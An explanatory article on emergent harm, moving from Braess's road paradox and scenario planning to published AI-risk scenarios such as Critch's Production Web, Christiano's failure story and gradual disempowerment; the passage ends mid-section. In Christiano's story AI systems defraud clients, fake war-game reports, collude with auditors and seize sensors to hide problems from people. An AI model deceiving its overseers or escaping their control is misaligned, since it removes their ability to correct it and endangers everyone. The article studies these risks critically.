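# Scenarios of societal harm from many separate automated decisions

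## How sensible separate decisions can add up to harm, and what a scenario is

Automated systems already choose driving routes, set prices and trade shares. Companies are also handing more of their decisions to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal with little or no human direction at each step. Each decision can be sensible for the person or firm that relies on it, but a great many of them together may still harm society. This is hard to study because much of the automation lies in the future, so researchers, analysts and writers have used stories, role-play and planning exercises to work out how harm might build up. The worry that people can each decide well and all end up worse off is much older than AI, and its clearest illustration involves roads.

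### Braess's road

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that opening a new road can lengthen every driver's journey. Easley and Kleinberg (2012) give an example with round numbers in *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory*. Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A slows with traffic, and its travel time in minutes is the number of drivers on it divided by 100. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in reverse order, so the road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes and the road from B to End slows with traffic in the same way.

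With only these two routes, traffic settles at 2,000 drivers on each, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. If more than 2,000 drivers went through A, that route would be slower, and some of them would save time by switching.

Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes practically no time to cross. The first driver to go from Start to A, across the link to B and on to End needs 20 minutes for the first stretch and 20.01 for the last, which saves almost 25 minutes. Others follow. Once 2,500 drivers use the link and the other 1,500 are still on the old route through B, the new route takes 25 + 40 = 65 minutes, the same as before. The other 1,500 now need 45 + 40 = 85 minutes, so they switch too. With all 4,000 on the link, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can do better by switching alone, because either old route would now take 85 minutes.

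Each driver is right to take the link. With 4,000 cars, a stretch that slows with traffic never takes more than 40 minutes, and a wide one always takes 45, so the link is quicker whatever the other drivers do, and better maps would not help. Yet the drivers together lose 1,000 hours every morning, which they could get back by all agreeing not to use the link. This is an example of emergent harm, which arises from many decisions together and which no single decision-maker intended or caused alone.

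The reason is that each driver ignores the delay they cause others. The last driver to switch cuts an 85-minute trip to 80. One more car on the road to A delays each of the 3,999 others by a hundredth of a minute, a little over half a second. None of them would notice, but the delays add up to about 40 minutes, against a gain of five. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides an externality. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, gives the full cost of one more driver as *t(x)* + *x·t′(x)*, where *x* is the number of drivers on a road and *t(x)* is the time it takes in minutes. The first term is the driver's own time, which is all that drivers respond to, and the second is the small extra delay *t′(x)* multiplied by the *x* people who suffer it.

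A toll equal to the second term makes travellers respond to both terms. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, check this with Braess's original figures, in which opening the link raises the travel time of each of six travellers from 83 to 92. With tolls of 30 on each of the two roads that slow most with traffic, and 3 on each of the other two old roads, travellers who still consider only themselves leave the link empty, and travel times return to 83.

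The example also contains two kinds of feedback loop that recur in stories about automated decisions. In balancing feedback, a change provokes a response that limits it. Before the link opens, any surplus of drivers on one route slows that route and sends some of them to the other. Congestion still has a balancing effect after the link opens, but it only shrinks the link's advantage over the old route through B from 25 minutes to 5. In reinforcing feedback, a change causes more of the same change. This appears in the example if we add the realistic detail that many people keep to a familiar route until their trip gets noticeably worse. A driver who leaves the old route through A for the link then adds a car to the last stretch of the route through B. Once the trip through B is noticeably worse, drivers there switch to the link too, and their cars slow the road to A for anyone still using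 the old route there.

The paradox occurs only within a certain range of traffic. With the numbers above, the link shortens trips when there are fewer than 3,000 drivers, lengthens them between 3,000 and 9,000, and goes unused above 9,000. Nagurney and Nagurney report the same pattern for Braess's own figures, where the harmful range is 2.58 to 8.89 travellers. Within such limits, the paradox is not rare. They cite a 1983 analysis by Steinberg and Zangwill, which concluded that it is about as likely to occur as not, and *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026) cites a proof by Valiant and Roughgarden that it is likely in a natural model of random networks.

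Where travel time rises in a straight line with traffic, drivers who choose their own routes spend at most four thirds of the total time that a perfect central planner would achieve. In models of real cities such as Istanbul and Chicago, the gap is typically a few percent, according to *Transportation Network Analysis*. In some well-known cases, traffic improved after a city closed a road, including 42nd Street in New York in 1990 and a tunnel in Seoul in 1999. But many of these cases come from the popular press, and nobody held the number of drivers constant, so they are suggestive at best.

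Navigation apps bring the problem closer to automated decisions, because software picks the route. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers who follow an app from zero to 100% in steps of ten. As the share rose, cars converged on fewer roads, and at full adoption they used up to 14% fewer road segments. In heavy traffic, the apps cut carbon emissions at first. In Rome, the benefit then reversed for four of the six services, and average emissions with Bing Maps ended up as much as 9.1% higher than with no app. A TomTom setting designed to save fuel showed a similar trend.

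In Milan, however, Google Maps and the TomTom services kept cutting emissions all the way to full adoption, by 19–22%. The simulated apps also relied on typical traffic for the hour, so they could not react to jams that their own advice created. Leaving out live rerouting, which is a balancing feedback, may make the concentration look worse than it would be on real streets.

### From Kahn's war stories to Shell's grid

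Braess could prove his result because he had fully specified the roads, the number of travellers and what each of them wanted. Nobody can do the same for an economy in which software does much of the buying, hiring and lending, but people can describe, step by step, how things might go. A scenario is a connected account of how a possible future could come about, offered without claiming that this future is the likely one. In *The Use of Scenarios*, the strategist Herman Kahn (1967), who did much to establish the method, similarly wrote that a scenario describes "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged".

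Kahn began as a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. In *The man who saw the future*, published in strategy+business, Art Kleiner traces the method to the late 1940s, when Kahn started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Leo Rosten, an acquaintance from the film world, suggested calling them scenarios. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (2014), Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and so convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some of them desirable.

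The method reached business through Pierre Wack, a planner at the French arm of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recounts a first attempt that combined two uncertainties, whether France would open its oil market and whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, which gave four possible futures. He was not impressed, because combining obvious uncertainties produced obvious and conflicting advice that managers could not use.

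At Shell's head office, where Wack worked with Ted Newland from 1971, his team studied the people whose decisions would drive the oil market. Exporters such as Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but could not usefully spend the extra income from pumping faster, while exporters with large populations and urgent uses for the money had smaller reserves. No country had both the oil and the motive to meet the demand that the industry expected, and holding back was a sensible choice for each government. In September 1972, a year before the oil crisis, the team presented Shell's top managers with a set of scenarios in which supply ran short and prices jumped.

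Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to this episode, and Kleiner credits the energy-crisis scenarios with helping Shell to prosper more than its rivals. The evidence is weaker than that reputation suggests, because it concerns one company and the fullest account comes from Wack, who ran the programme. Wack admits that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios, and Kleiner lists later warnings that the company seemed to ignore. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future. Wack's stated aim was to change how managers pictured the oil market, which is much harder to measure than whether a prediction came true.

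The method that grew out of this work is called intuitive logics. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) call it the standard scenario method in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, and Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) set out its eight stages in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. The example here is an invented city transport office.

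1. The participants settle on a focal issue. The transport office asks what navigation apps will do to its streets over the next ten years.
2. They list the driving forces that bear on it, such as the share of drivers who use an app, new roads, fuel prices, and rules on which streets an app may recommend.
3. They group the forces into clusters and draw each cluster as a diagram of causes and effects that ends in one outcome, say the length of the average commute. The diagram leaves open whether the commute gets longer or shorter.
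4. For every cluster they write two opposite versions, which end in the two most extreme outcomes that they still find plausible.
5. They rank the clusters by how uncertain the outcome is and how strongly it would affect the focal issue, and keep the top two.
6. They make these two clusters the axes of a two-by-two grid, so that each quadrant pairs one extreme of the first with one extreme of the second.
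7. They add short descriptions of the world in each quadrant.
8. They expand the descriptions into four stories that explain how each world came about.

Most of the value for studying emergent harm is in stage 3, because a diagram of causes and effects can reveal feedback loops. The grid is less suitable because it keeps only two clusters, and harm of Braess's kind may come from the interaction of several. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) says that, unfortunately, the grid is so dominant that most practitioners do not know it is only one of more than two dozen techniques. Kahn's older form, a single sequence of events leading to a single situation, is often better for showing how a particular harm could accumulate.

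The word "plausible" in stage 4 is deliberate. A story is plausible if people judge that it could happen given what they know. Scenario planners use plausibility instead of probability because they think probabilities rely on past experience and so may understate how extreme the future can be. Derbyshire and colleagues doubt that this helps much, since people also judge plausibility by past experience, and the participants in their experiment interpreted the two words in much the same way.

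### What a forecast adds, and how to score one

A probability forecast is a number for how likely a defined event is to happen by a stated date. The event has to be put as a resolvable question, which is one worded so that anyone can later agree whether the answer was yes or no. "Will navigation apps make traffic worse?" is not resolvable, but a forecaster could instead ask, "Will the average weekday trip from Start to End take longer than 75 minutes in November, according to the city's sensors?"

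The usual score for a forecast, once the outcome is known, is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

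Because the score squares the difference between forecast and outcome, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who reports 70% can expect an average score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.25, which is worse because lower is better. The exaggerator loses out because the penalty is so large when the event doesn't happen. A single score says little about skill, since a good forecaster will often be on the wrong side of a 70% call, but an average over a hundred questions is strong evidence.

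Scenarios can't be scored in this way. Wack's 1972 stories placed the oil shortage in 1975, when an important price agreement was due for renegotiation, but the crisis arrived in the autumn of 1973. Anyone who had read the date as a forecast and put a low probability on a crisis before 1974 would have scored badly. The stories still succeeded as scenarios because they explained why a shortage was coming. But the lack of a score also protects bad scenarios, because an author whose story never comes true can always reply that it was only a possibility.

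Wack thought forecasts tended to fail exactly when companies needed them most. He cited the median prediction of five prominent forecasters in the summer of 1981, which was that US output would grow by 2.1% in 1982. It fell by 1.8%. His complaint is fair for single-figure forecasts but weaker against probability forecasts, which can include a 20% chance of recession alongside an expectation of growth. Scenarios and forecasts are also used to answer different questions, and some methods combine them.

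### Long chains and many stories

A story has a probability even if its author doesn't state one. By the conjunction rule, a chain of events can never be more probable than any single event in it. Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given that the previous ones have happened. The chance that the story is still on track is 51% after three steps, 33% after five, and 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, after all ten.

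Detail therefore makes a story less probable, even as it makes the story easier to picture. How much less probable depends on how strongly the steps are linked. If each step follows from the last with 95% probability, because the same pressure drives all of them, ten steps still leave a 60% chance. A critic who calls a scenario improbable just because it has many steps overlooks the strength of the links, which matters as much as their number.

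Wack applied the conjunction rule at Shell. Many managers assumed that oil supply would keep up with demand, so his team wrote that assumption out as a scenario and called it the "three-miracles" story. The first miracle was geological. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves it would have to contribute, but only a very small chance that all of them would do so at once. (With just three provinces and independent odds, the chance would be 2.7%.) The second was that every major producer would be willing to drain its reserves to suit its customers. The third was that there would be no war, accident or surge in demand, since no spare capacity would remain. People usually apply the conjunction rule to dramatic stories, but here it showed that business as usual was unlikely, because that also required many things to happen together.

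The rule applies to a single story, but many different stories can lead to the same kind of outcome. Suppose there are twenty accounts of how a city's traffic seizes up, each with a probability of 1%, and no two can both come true. The chance that traffic seizes up in one of these ways is the sum, 20%. An improbable story can therefore illustrate a much more probable kind of outcome, and pointing out that events will almost certainly not unfold as written does not refute the story.

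This only works if the twenty stories are different and the 1% given to each is justified. Versions that differ only in the names of the companies share a single 1%. A reader also can't tell from one vivid example whether there are nineteen others.

In Braess's network, the 4,000 drivers could switch to the new link in any order. Each order is too improbable to predict, but the travel times ensure that all of them end with 80-minute trips. An author writing about a whole economy has to argue that the outcome doesn't depend on the exact order of events, by showing that if one step failed to happen, something else would probably take its place and lead to the same result.

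## The Production Web: one story told in several versions

On 31 March 2021, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, posted a set of stories online in which AI wipes out humanity and nobody in particular is to blame. The post is called *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that many actors hold power instead of one. Critch told the same story several times, changing who does what, to show that the outcome doesn't depend on the exact order of events.

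### From management software to missing oxygen

In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing tech companies turn it into "management assistant" software. The software analyzes a company's cash flows, workflows and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff and even settle conflicts without them. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, including some chief executives.

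The more automated a company is, the faster it negotiates and the more deals it can handle. Mostly automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities start trading with each other and with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together they make everything they need to keep operating, and this group of companies is the production web. One member adapts the software to do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software, which creates a self-reinforcing loop. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced their human workers with software and robots, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

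People have little reason to object, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The automated companies switch to purely digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace the payments. Lawyers can't make an antitrust case, because they would have to show that consumers are worse off, and consumers are doing well. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

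Each company is, loosely speaking, maximising production in its industry. Its true objective is a large network of numbers, tuned by developers early in the boom, that nobody can read. By the time people agree that these objectives are incompatible with their survival, the companies' facilities are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

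### The same ending with a different cast

In version 1b, the first product is a coding assistant for engineers. Some firms use it to write negotiation software, and the automation of management comes later. Version 1c changes how banks and governments respond to the companies. Some banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how this benefits society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then do the same or lose importance. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would take a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Both versions end the same way as 1a.

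Critch calls the pattern the versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that reaches the same result whichever actors carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different times. It is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

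A robust process probably has what he calls a control loop, something that corrects departures from the path. In the Production Web, this is competitive pressure to produce. A firm that keeps its human managers loses business to faster rivals until it automates or closes. This balancing feedback limits any move away from automation. A reinforcing feedback drives the trend toward automation, since each firm that automates puts more pressure on the rest and gives other automated firms another fast trading partner.

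One remedy is to change the agents, so that every AI system and company has a strong preference against the marginalisation or extinction of humans. Another is to change the pressure on them, by reducing competition to a tolerable level and giving companies more cooperative ways to deal with each other. On Braess's road, the first would mean drivers who care about the delay they cause others, and the second would mean a toll. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary. He also says more work is needed to establish what level of competitive pressure would be tolerable in any given industry, which leaves the second remedy without a target.

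### Wars and economies at machine speed

The second part of Critch's post describes faster scenarios. In "Flash War", two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other they report to human officers who have public instructions to retaliate. A malfunction starts the war in both. The robust process here is deterring threats with threats. Critch accepts that the war is also an accident and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely, but the standing threats are as much a cause as the malfunction.

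Version 1d of the Production Web takes little more than a year. On day 1 a fictional company launches a digital currency and gives away bargaining software. Programmers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which here are businesses that software runs by itself. Five DAOs exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, partly because some DAOs run anonymous news sites that leak true information at useful moments. The DAOs build free homes and robotic farms. They also broker worldwide nuclear disarmament, and armed drones visit some of the leaders. In the second year three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and people die out as in the earlier versions. Each factory builds five new ones a day, so one would become 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials.

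Critch included the fast stories because software makes a larger share of the decisions in them, so a computer scientist could specify them more completely and then see what changes when slower humans take over some steps. This is a sensible research plan, but 1d is a weaker scenario than 1a. Most steps in 1a extend what companies already do, whereas 1d requires software to learn to predict human institutions extremely reliably within 90 days.

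### How much the variations prove

The shared ending of the three versions is not good evidence that the outcome is robust, because Critch decided on the ending in advance. He made 1b by editing 1a, with deletions struck through and additions in bold, and the final paragraph is the same in all three. That paragraph therefore can't show whether the earlier events lead to it. When counting the paths to this outcome, 1a and 1b are close to a single path.

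The exercise separates the details that don't matter from the assumptions that do. Every version assumes that automated firms outcompete the others, that governments fail to keep up, that the companies' objectives differ from what people need, and that nobody can switch the companies off in time. A real test would vary these assumptions. Version 1c comes closest, because in it banks and governments do respond, but they fail because countries compete for investment. That reason is credible but not conclusive, since a large economy could also refuse to buy from companies that ignore its rules, a possibility missing from the story.

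The assumption about competition is also open to doubt. One reviewer, who considered the post among the most important ever written on the subject, objected that in nearly all the scenarios a significant part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may revolt. Critch defends the assumption by arguing that readers who find the stories easy to envision probably do so because they find the market forces realistic. This is weak support, because an improbable story can also be easy to picture.

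Nobody can say how much competition it would take for the Production Web to cause harm, or whether today's economy is in the dangerous range. The scenario has no equivalent of the calculation for Braess's road, which shows how much traffic makes the link harmful.

The control loop also doesn't explain the ending. Competition gives firms a reason to automate, but a fully automated economy could still belong to people and feed them.

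### Where does the firm turn against its owners?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pressed this point in the comments under the post. By alignment he means getting AI systems to try to do what the people using them want. He pointed out that a firm whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would also automate, join the same network of trades and produce about as efficiently as possible, and would then use the proceeds for its shareholders. He asked where such a firm would spend its resources against their interests. If food and oxygen were running out, he argued, an aligned AI chief executive should put as much effort into securing them as into building factories, and should at least tell the board what was happening.

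Critch answered with a scene that the original stories leave out. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly so that the board can correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, and the board increasingly tells it to act without them. It may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Each step reduces alignment only slightly. Critch therefore prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and he warns against rounding numbers close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

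This improves the story a good deal because it gives readers a decision to examine. The story also has the same structure as Braess's road. As long as the drift from one skipped meeting is small, each board gains by skipping its meeting whatever the other boards do, but all the boards would be better off if they agreed to keep meeting.

Christiano was not persuaded. He considered it a central example of misalignment when an AI keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants, and he saw preventing this as the purpose of alignment research. He also thought competitive pressure was far too weak to force the outcome in the story. Suppose that investors on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one group reinvests only 95% and spends the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the group's share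 of it will have fallen by about half. If everyone earns the same return on wealth, the loss is smaller. The group's wealth grows 95/99 as fast as the economy, so its share falls to 10,000 to the power of −0.04, or 69% of what it was. Either way, the group could live very comfortably while its share shrank only slowly.

Critch replied that a subculture devoted to growth could give its country a lead too small to alarm anyone, and that other countries would then copy it. He added that simple goals such as production are easier to bargain over than complicated goals such as human welfare, so the productive parts of rival societies might cooperate better than the societies themselves do. Christiano asked for an example, and asked why an American manufacturer would share its methods with a Chinese one when firms that gave their methods away would lose out to firms that sold them. Critch answered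 that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. But anyone able to bargain could make that kind of deal, so it gives production-minded firms no special advantage.

Other commenters doubted that aligned systems would let things go that far. One objection was that a loyal AI chief executive could propose an agreement to the other companies. One commenter argued that honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the great powers that they were about to die, and that these leaders are few enough to make a deal and have a very strong motive to do so. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that humanity would die out this century through two or more cultures each gradually giving up control of their technology, and at most about a 3% chance of a world takeover by a single power. The 10% covers a whole class of outcomes, and he never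 gave a number for the Production Web itself.

Much of the disagreement is about how much work it takes for a board to check an AI chief executive. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, then competition is leading boards to skip an easy check, and easing the competition would bring it back. If a proper check takes a large share of the effort that went into building the system, then engineers never solved the technical problem, and Christiano's diagnosis fits better. Critch and Christiano agreed that solving alignment would help prevent the disaster. Critch accepted another researcher's summary that the story needs failures of both alignment and coordination, and that fixing either would make it much less plausible. Christiano said that alignment would be enough to prevent this particular disaster, though not every danger from AI.

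### An economy without customers

Critch lists Scott Alexander's 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?* among his forerunners. Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars, where the people involved have many goals besides profit. The inventor believes that technology can improve the human race, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother at the end of the chain wants a car to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software, and each change is good for profits. An automated investment fund buys the company. Finally, the customers change too, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy would keep growing but would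 no longer serve anyone.

His simplest case has only two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, the other uses those robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. They could keep expanding even if no one else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander then gives a reason why this shouldn't happen, five years before Christiano raised a similar objection. The first companies must sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of trade leads back to something that a person wants. Nobody has a motive to finance a closed loop, so one could form only by accident. He notes that small accidents do happen, as when two pricing algorithms drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. He also worries that errors could add up over a long chain. If there are a hundred layers between a mining company and the nearest human customer,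 and each serves the next slightly wrongly, what the mining company does could be far from what people want. For illustration, if each layer passed on 99% of what people want, about 37% would be left after a hundred layers.

That arithmetic is the same as Critch's and has the same weakness, because it assumes nobody corrects the errors along the way. Customers who get the wrong thing usually complain or stop paying. Alexander claimed much less for his story than Critch did. He wrote that he doesn't expect this future, because he thinks a superintelligent AI would probably transform the world before anyone could build an economy around it.

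### Christiano's own story

A week after Critch's post, on 7 April 2021, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He had written it a few months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him of it. Outer alignment is the part of the alignment problem that concerns whether the goal set in training matches what the designers want.

In this story AI systems come to run factories, investment and much of the military, and soon people can no longer judge the systems' plans. Christiano tells a similar story in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* and explains why this could happen. The systems have seen far more data about their domains than any human, they think very quickly, and there are very many of them. People may also automate the work of understanding a domain well enough to use AI in it. So in the story people judge the plans by results they can check, such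 as whether their investments rise and whether their cities survive in war games.

Early on, the systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city while faking good news from it. People respond sensibly, by penalising any fraud that comes to light later and by adding cameras, satellites and auditors of the auditors. This works for a while, but the world is changing faster and faster, and only other AI systems can understand the new safeguards. Stopping would mean falling behind China militarily. People train watchdog systems to look for danger, but these always find something frightening to report. People can't tell the real warnings from the false ones, so they stop listening. In the end the systems seize the sensors and data centres so that every report looks perfect, and they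 stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere, leaving humans dead or powerless.

Balancing feedback has a different role in Christiano's story. Critch's governments respond too weakly, while Christiano's people correct every error they can see, leaving only errors that no sensor detects. The story also answers the question Christiano had put to Critch. He said in the comments that every machine in it is misaligned, since each one seeks outcomes that people will later judge to be good, which isn't the same as seeking good outcomes. The harm is still emergent from the people's side, because no single decision to rely on a machine causes it, but it doesn't come from aligned machines interfering with one another.

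Christiano said that alignment is harder in the story than he expected, society copes more competently, and the outcome is worse, and he placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. These percentiles do not mean that the story has a 10–20% chance of coming true. If the three were independent, the chance of a future at least this extreme on all of them would be between 0.1% (0.1³) and 0.8% (0.2³). But harder alignment makes a bad outcome more likely and a competent society makes it less likely, so the probabilities can't simply be multiplied. In an interview that December, he used the same range for a different estimate, when he guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, averaged over futures where alignment succeeds and futures where it fails (Filan and Christiano, 2021).

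He also varied his story more usefully than Critch did, by changing its assumptions and saying how the plot would change. With less competent institutions, he expected fraud and theft everywhere and a much earlier collapse. If the machines pursued some hidden goal of their own, they would usually turn on people sooner. In the story, about three years separate a slightly strange world from one that AI has completely transformed. He guessed that the real change would take anywhere from three to thirty years. A slower change would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

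Two similar stories by researchers who disagree may not be two independent pieces of evidence. Christiano says that a wider community had been refining such stories together and that this shaped his own, so the resemblance may reflect shared assumptions as much as anything about the future.

### From stories to a classification

Two years later Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used stories like these to sort the ways in which AI could harm a whole society. *TASRA* (2023), short for a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI, asks whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as one, and whether they mean to cause it. The method comes from fault trees, with which safety engineers divide the possible causes of a failure into branches that leave nothing out. The result is six types of risk:

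1. Diffusion of responsibility, where no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology
2. Effects that are bigger than the creators expected
3. Effects that are worse than they expected
4. Wilful indifference to harm
5. Use of AI as a weapon by criminals
6. Use of AI as a weapon by states

Emergent harm mostly belongs to the first type, which also covers cases that don't fit the other five because they have no creator whose intentions one could ask about. This is an advantage over classifications that start from the maker's intentions. Leaving nothing out is a modest achievement, though, since, as *TASRA* points out, sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would do the same. The classification also can't be used to estimate how likely each type is.

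A revised Production Web is the main example of the first type. The companies now want a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. This explains the mismatch between the companies and the public more clearly than "maximising production" did. Critch and Russell also cite earlier industries that people built and then struggled to control, such as fossil fuels and tobacco. These examples support the claim that a profitable industry can resist regulation for a long time, but they don't show that one can run without customers.

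The ending changes the most. Humanity notices the danger while it still has a choice, and has to decide when and how to stop the companies by force. In the best case, it shuts them down but suffers decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. In the worst, it fights the companies or dies out before it can organise a defence. Extinction, the one fixed element in 2021, is now only one possible outcome, but every version still includes the loss of control that comes before it. Later authors centred their scenarios on this loss of control, which they called gradual disempowerment.

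The remedies have also become more specific, and most of them concern the system as a whole. Critch and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms as they do food and drugs, and to require companies to report their use of computing power as they already do with money. They also want one or more institutions to monitor how algorithms interact worldwide and to check regularly that people could still shut down the automated economy. They warn that rules that only some places adopt may merely determine where harmful algorithms operate, which is how regulation failed in version 1c.

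## Two scenarios of slow loss of human influence

The Production Web is mainly about losing control of the economy. Two later scenarios extend the loss to politics, culture and public trust. In one, AI weakens society in many places until a single shock makes it collapse. In the other, people slowly stop mattering to the institutions that used to depend on them, which can happen without any collapse.

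### The perfect storm of 2040

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's potential to thrive). In a decisive catastrophe, a single abrupt event causes the damage. Her example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. More computing power helps it find better strategies, which bring it more computing power, until no other part of society is strong enough to stop it. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller AI harms wear down society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a major effect.

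Researchers usually discuss the smaller harms, such as disinformation and loss of privacy, as ethical or social problems and keep them apart from existential risk. Kasirzadeh thinks this leaves a blind spot, because people who study each harm separately may not notice how the harms combine. To show how they could, she offers a thought experiment that takes place in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for:

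- M, manipulation: personalised propaganda and deepfakes make rational public debate nearly impossible.
- I, insecurity: criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people struggle to tell real documents and messages from fakes.
- S and T, surveillance and erosion of trust: democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens, who start to censor themselves.
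- E, economic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
- R, rights infringement: constant data collection erodes privacy and free expression, and AI systems single people out unfairly.

These harms are worse together because each one weakens a safeguard against another. Voters could demand help for people who have lost their jobs, but propaganda has ruined the debate in which they might agree on it, and companies resist the taxes that would pay for a basic income. Citizens could protest against surveillance, but people who think they are being watched tend to keep quiet. Governments could work together against cybercrime, but many belong to rival blocs.

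Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Errors in AI systems that hardly mattered in normal times now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

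The scenario's trigger, an attack that blacks out three continents, doesn't suit the argument very well. Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that accumulated damage could make society so fragile that a modest disturbance would bring it down, but this attack would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A better illustration would be a small failure, such as one regional blackout, that society would survive in 2025 but not in 2040. The attack is also deliberate, so only the fragility is emergent harm.

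Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 went from a regional health crisis to a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but economies recovered from it, and her hypothesis requires a collapse without recovery.

She does not estimate the scenario's probability, predict its timing or say where the critical thresholds lie. She proposes a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do with risks to the banking system, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

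### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Economies, cultures and governments now serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. They think a larger reason is that these institutions can't run without people. Firms need workers, whose wages also make them customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People easily overlook how much this dependence matters because they have never seen a society without it.

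Most people can buy what they want because they are paid for useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. If AI does the work more cheaply, most people lose their wages and, with them, their power as customers. Competition pushes firms to replace workers with AI, as in Critch's story. So do rules on minimum wages and working conditions, which raise the cost of human workers and don't apply to machines. Fewer people also train for a profession when they expect AI to take it over, which gives employers even more reason to use AI.

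Wages may give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

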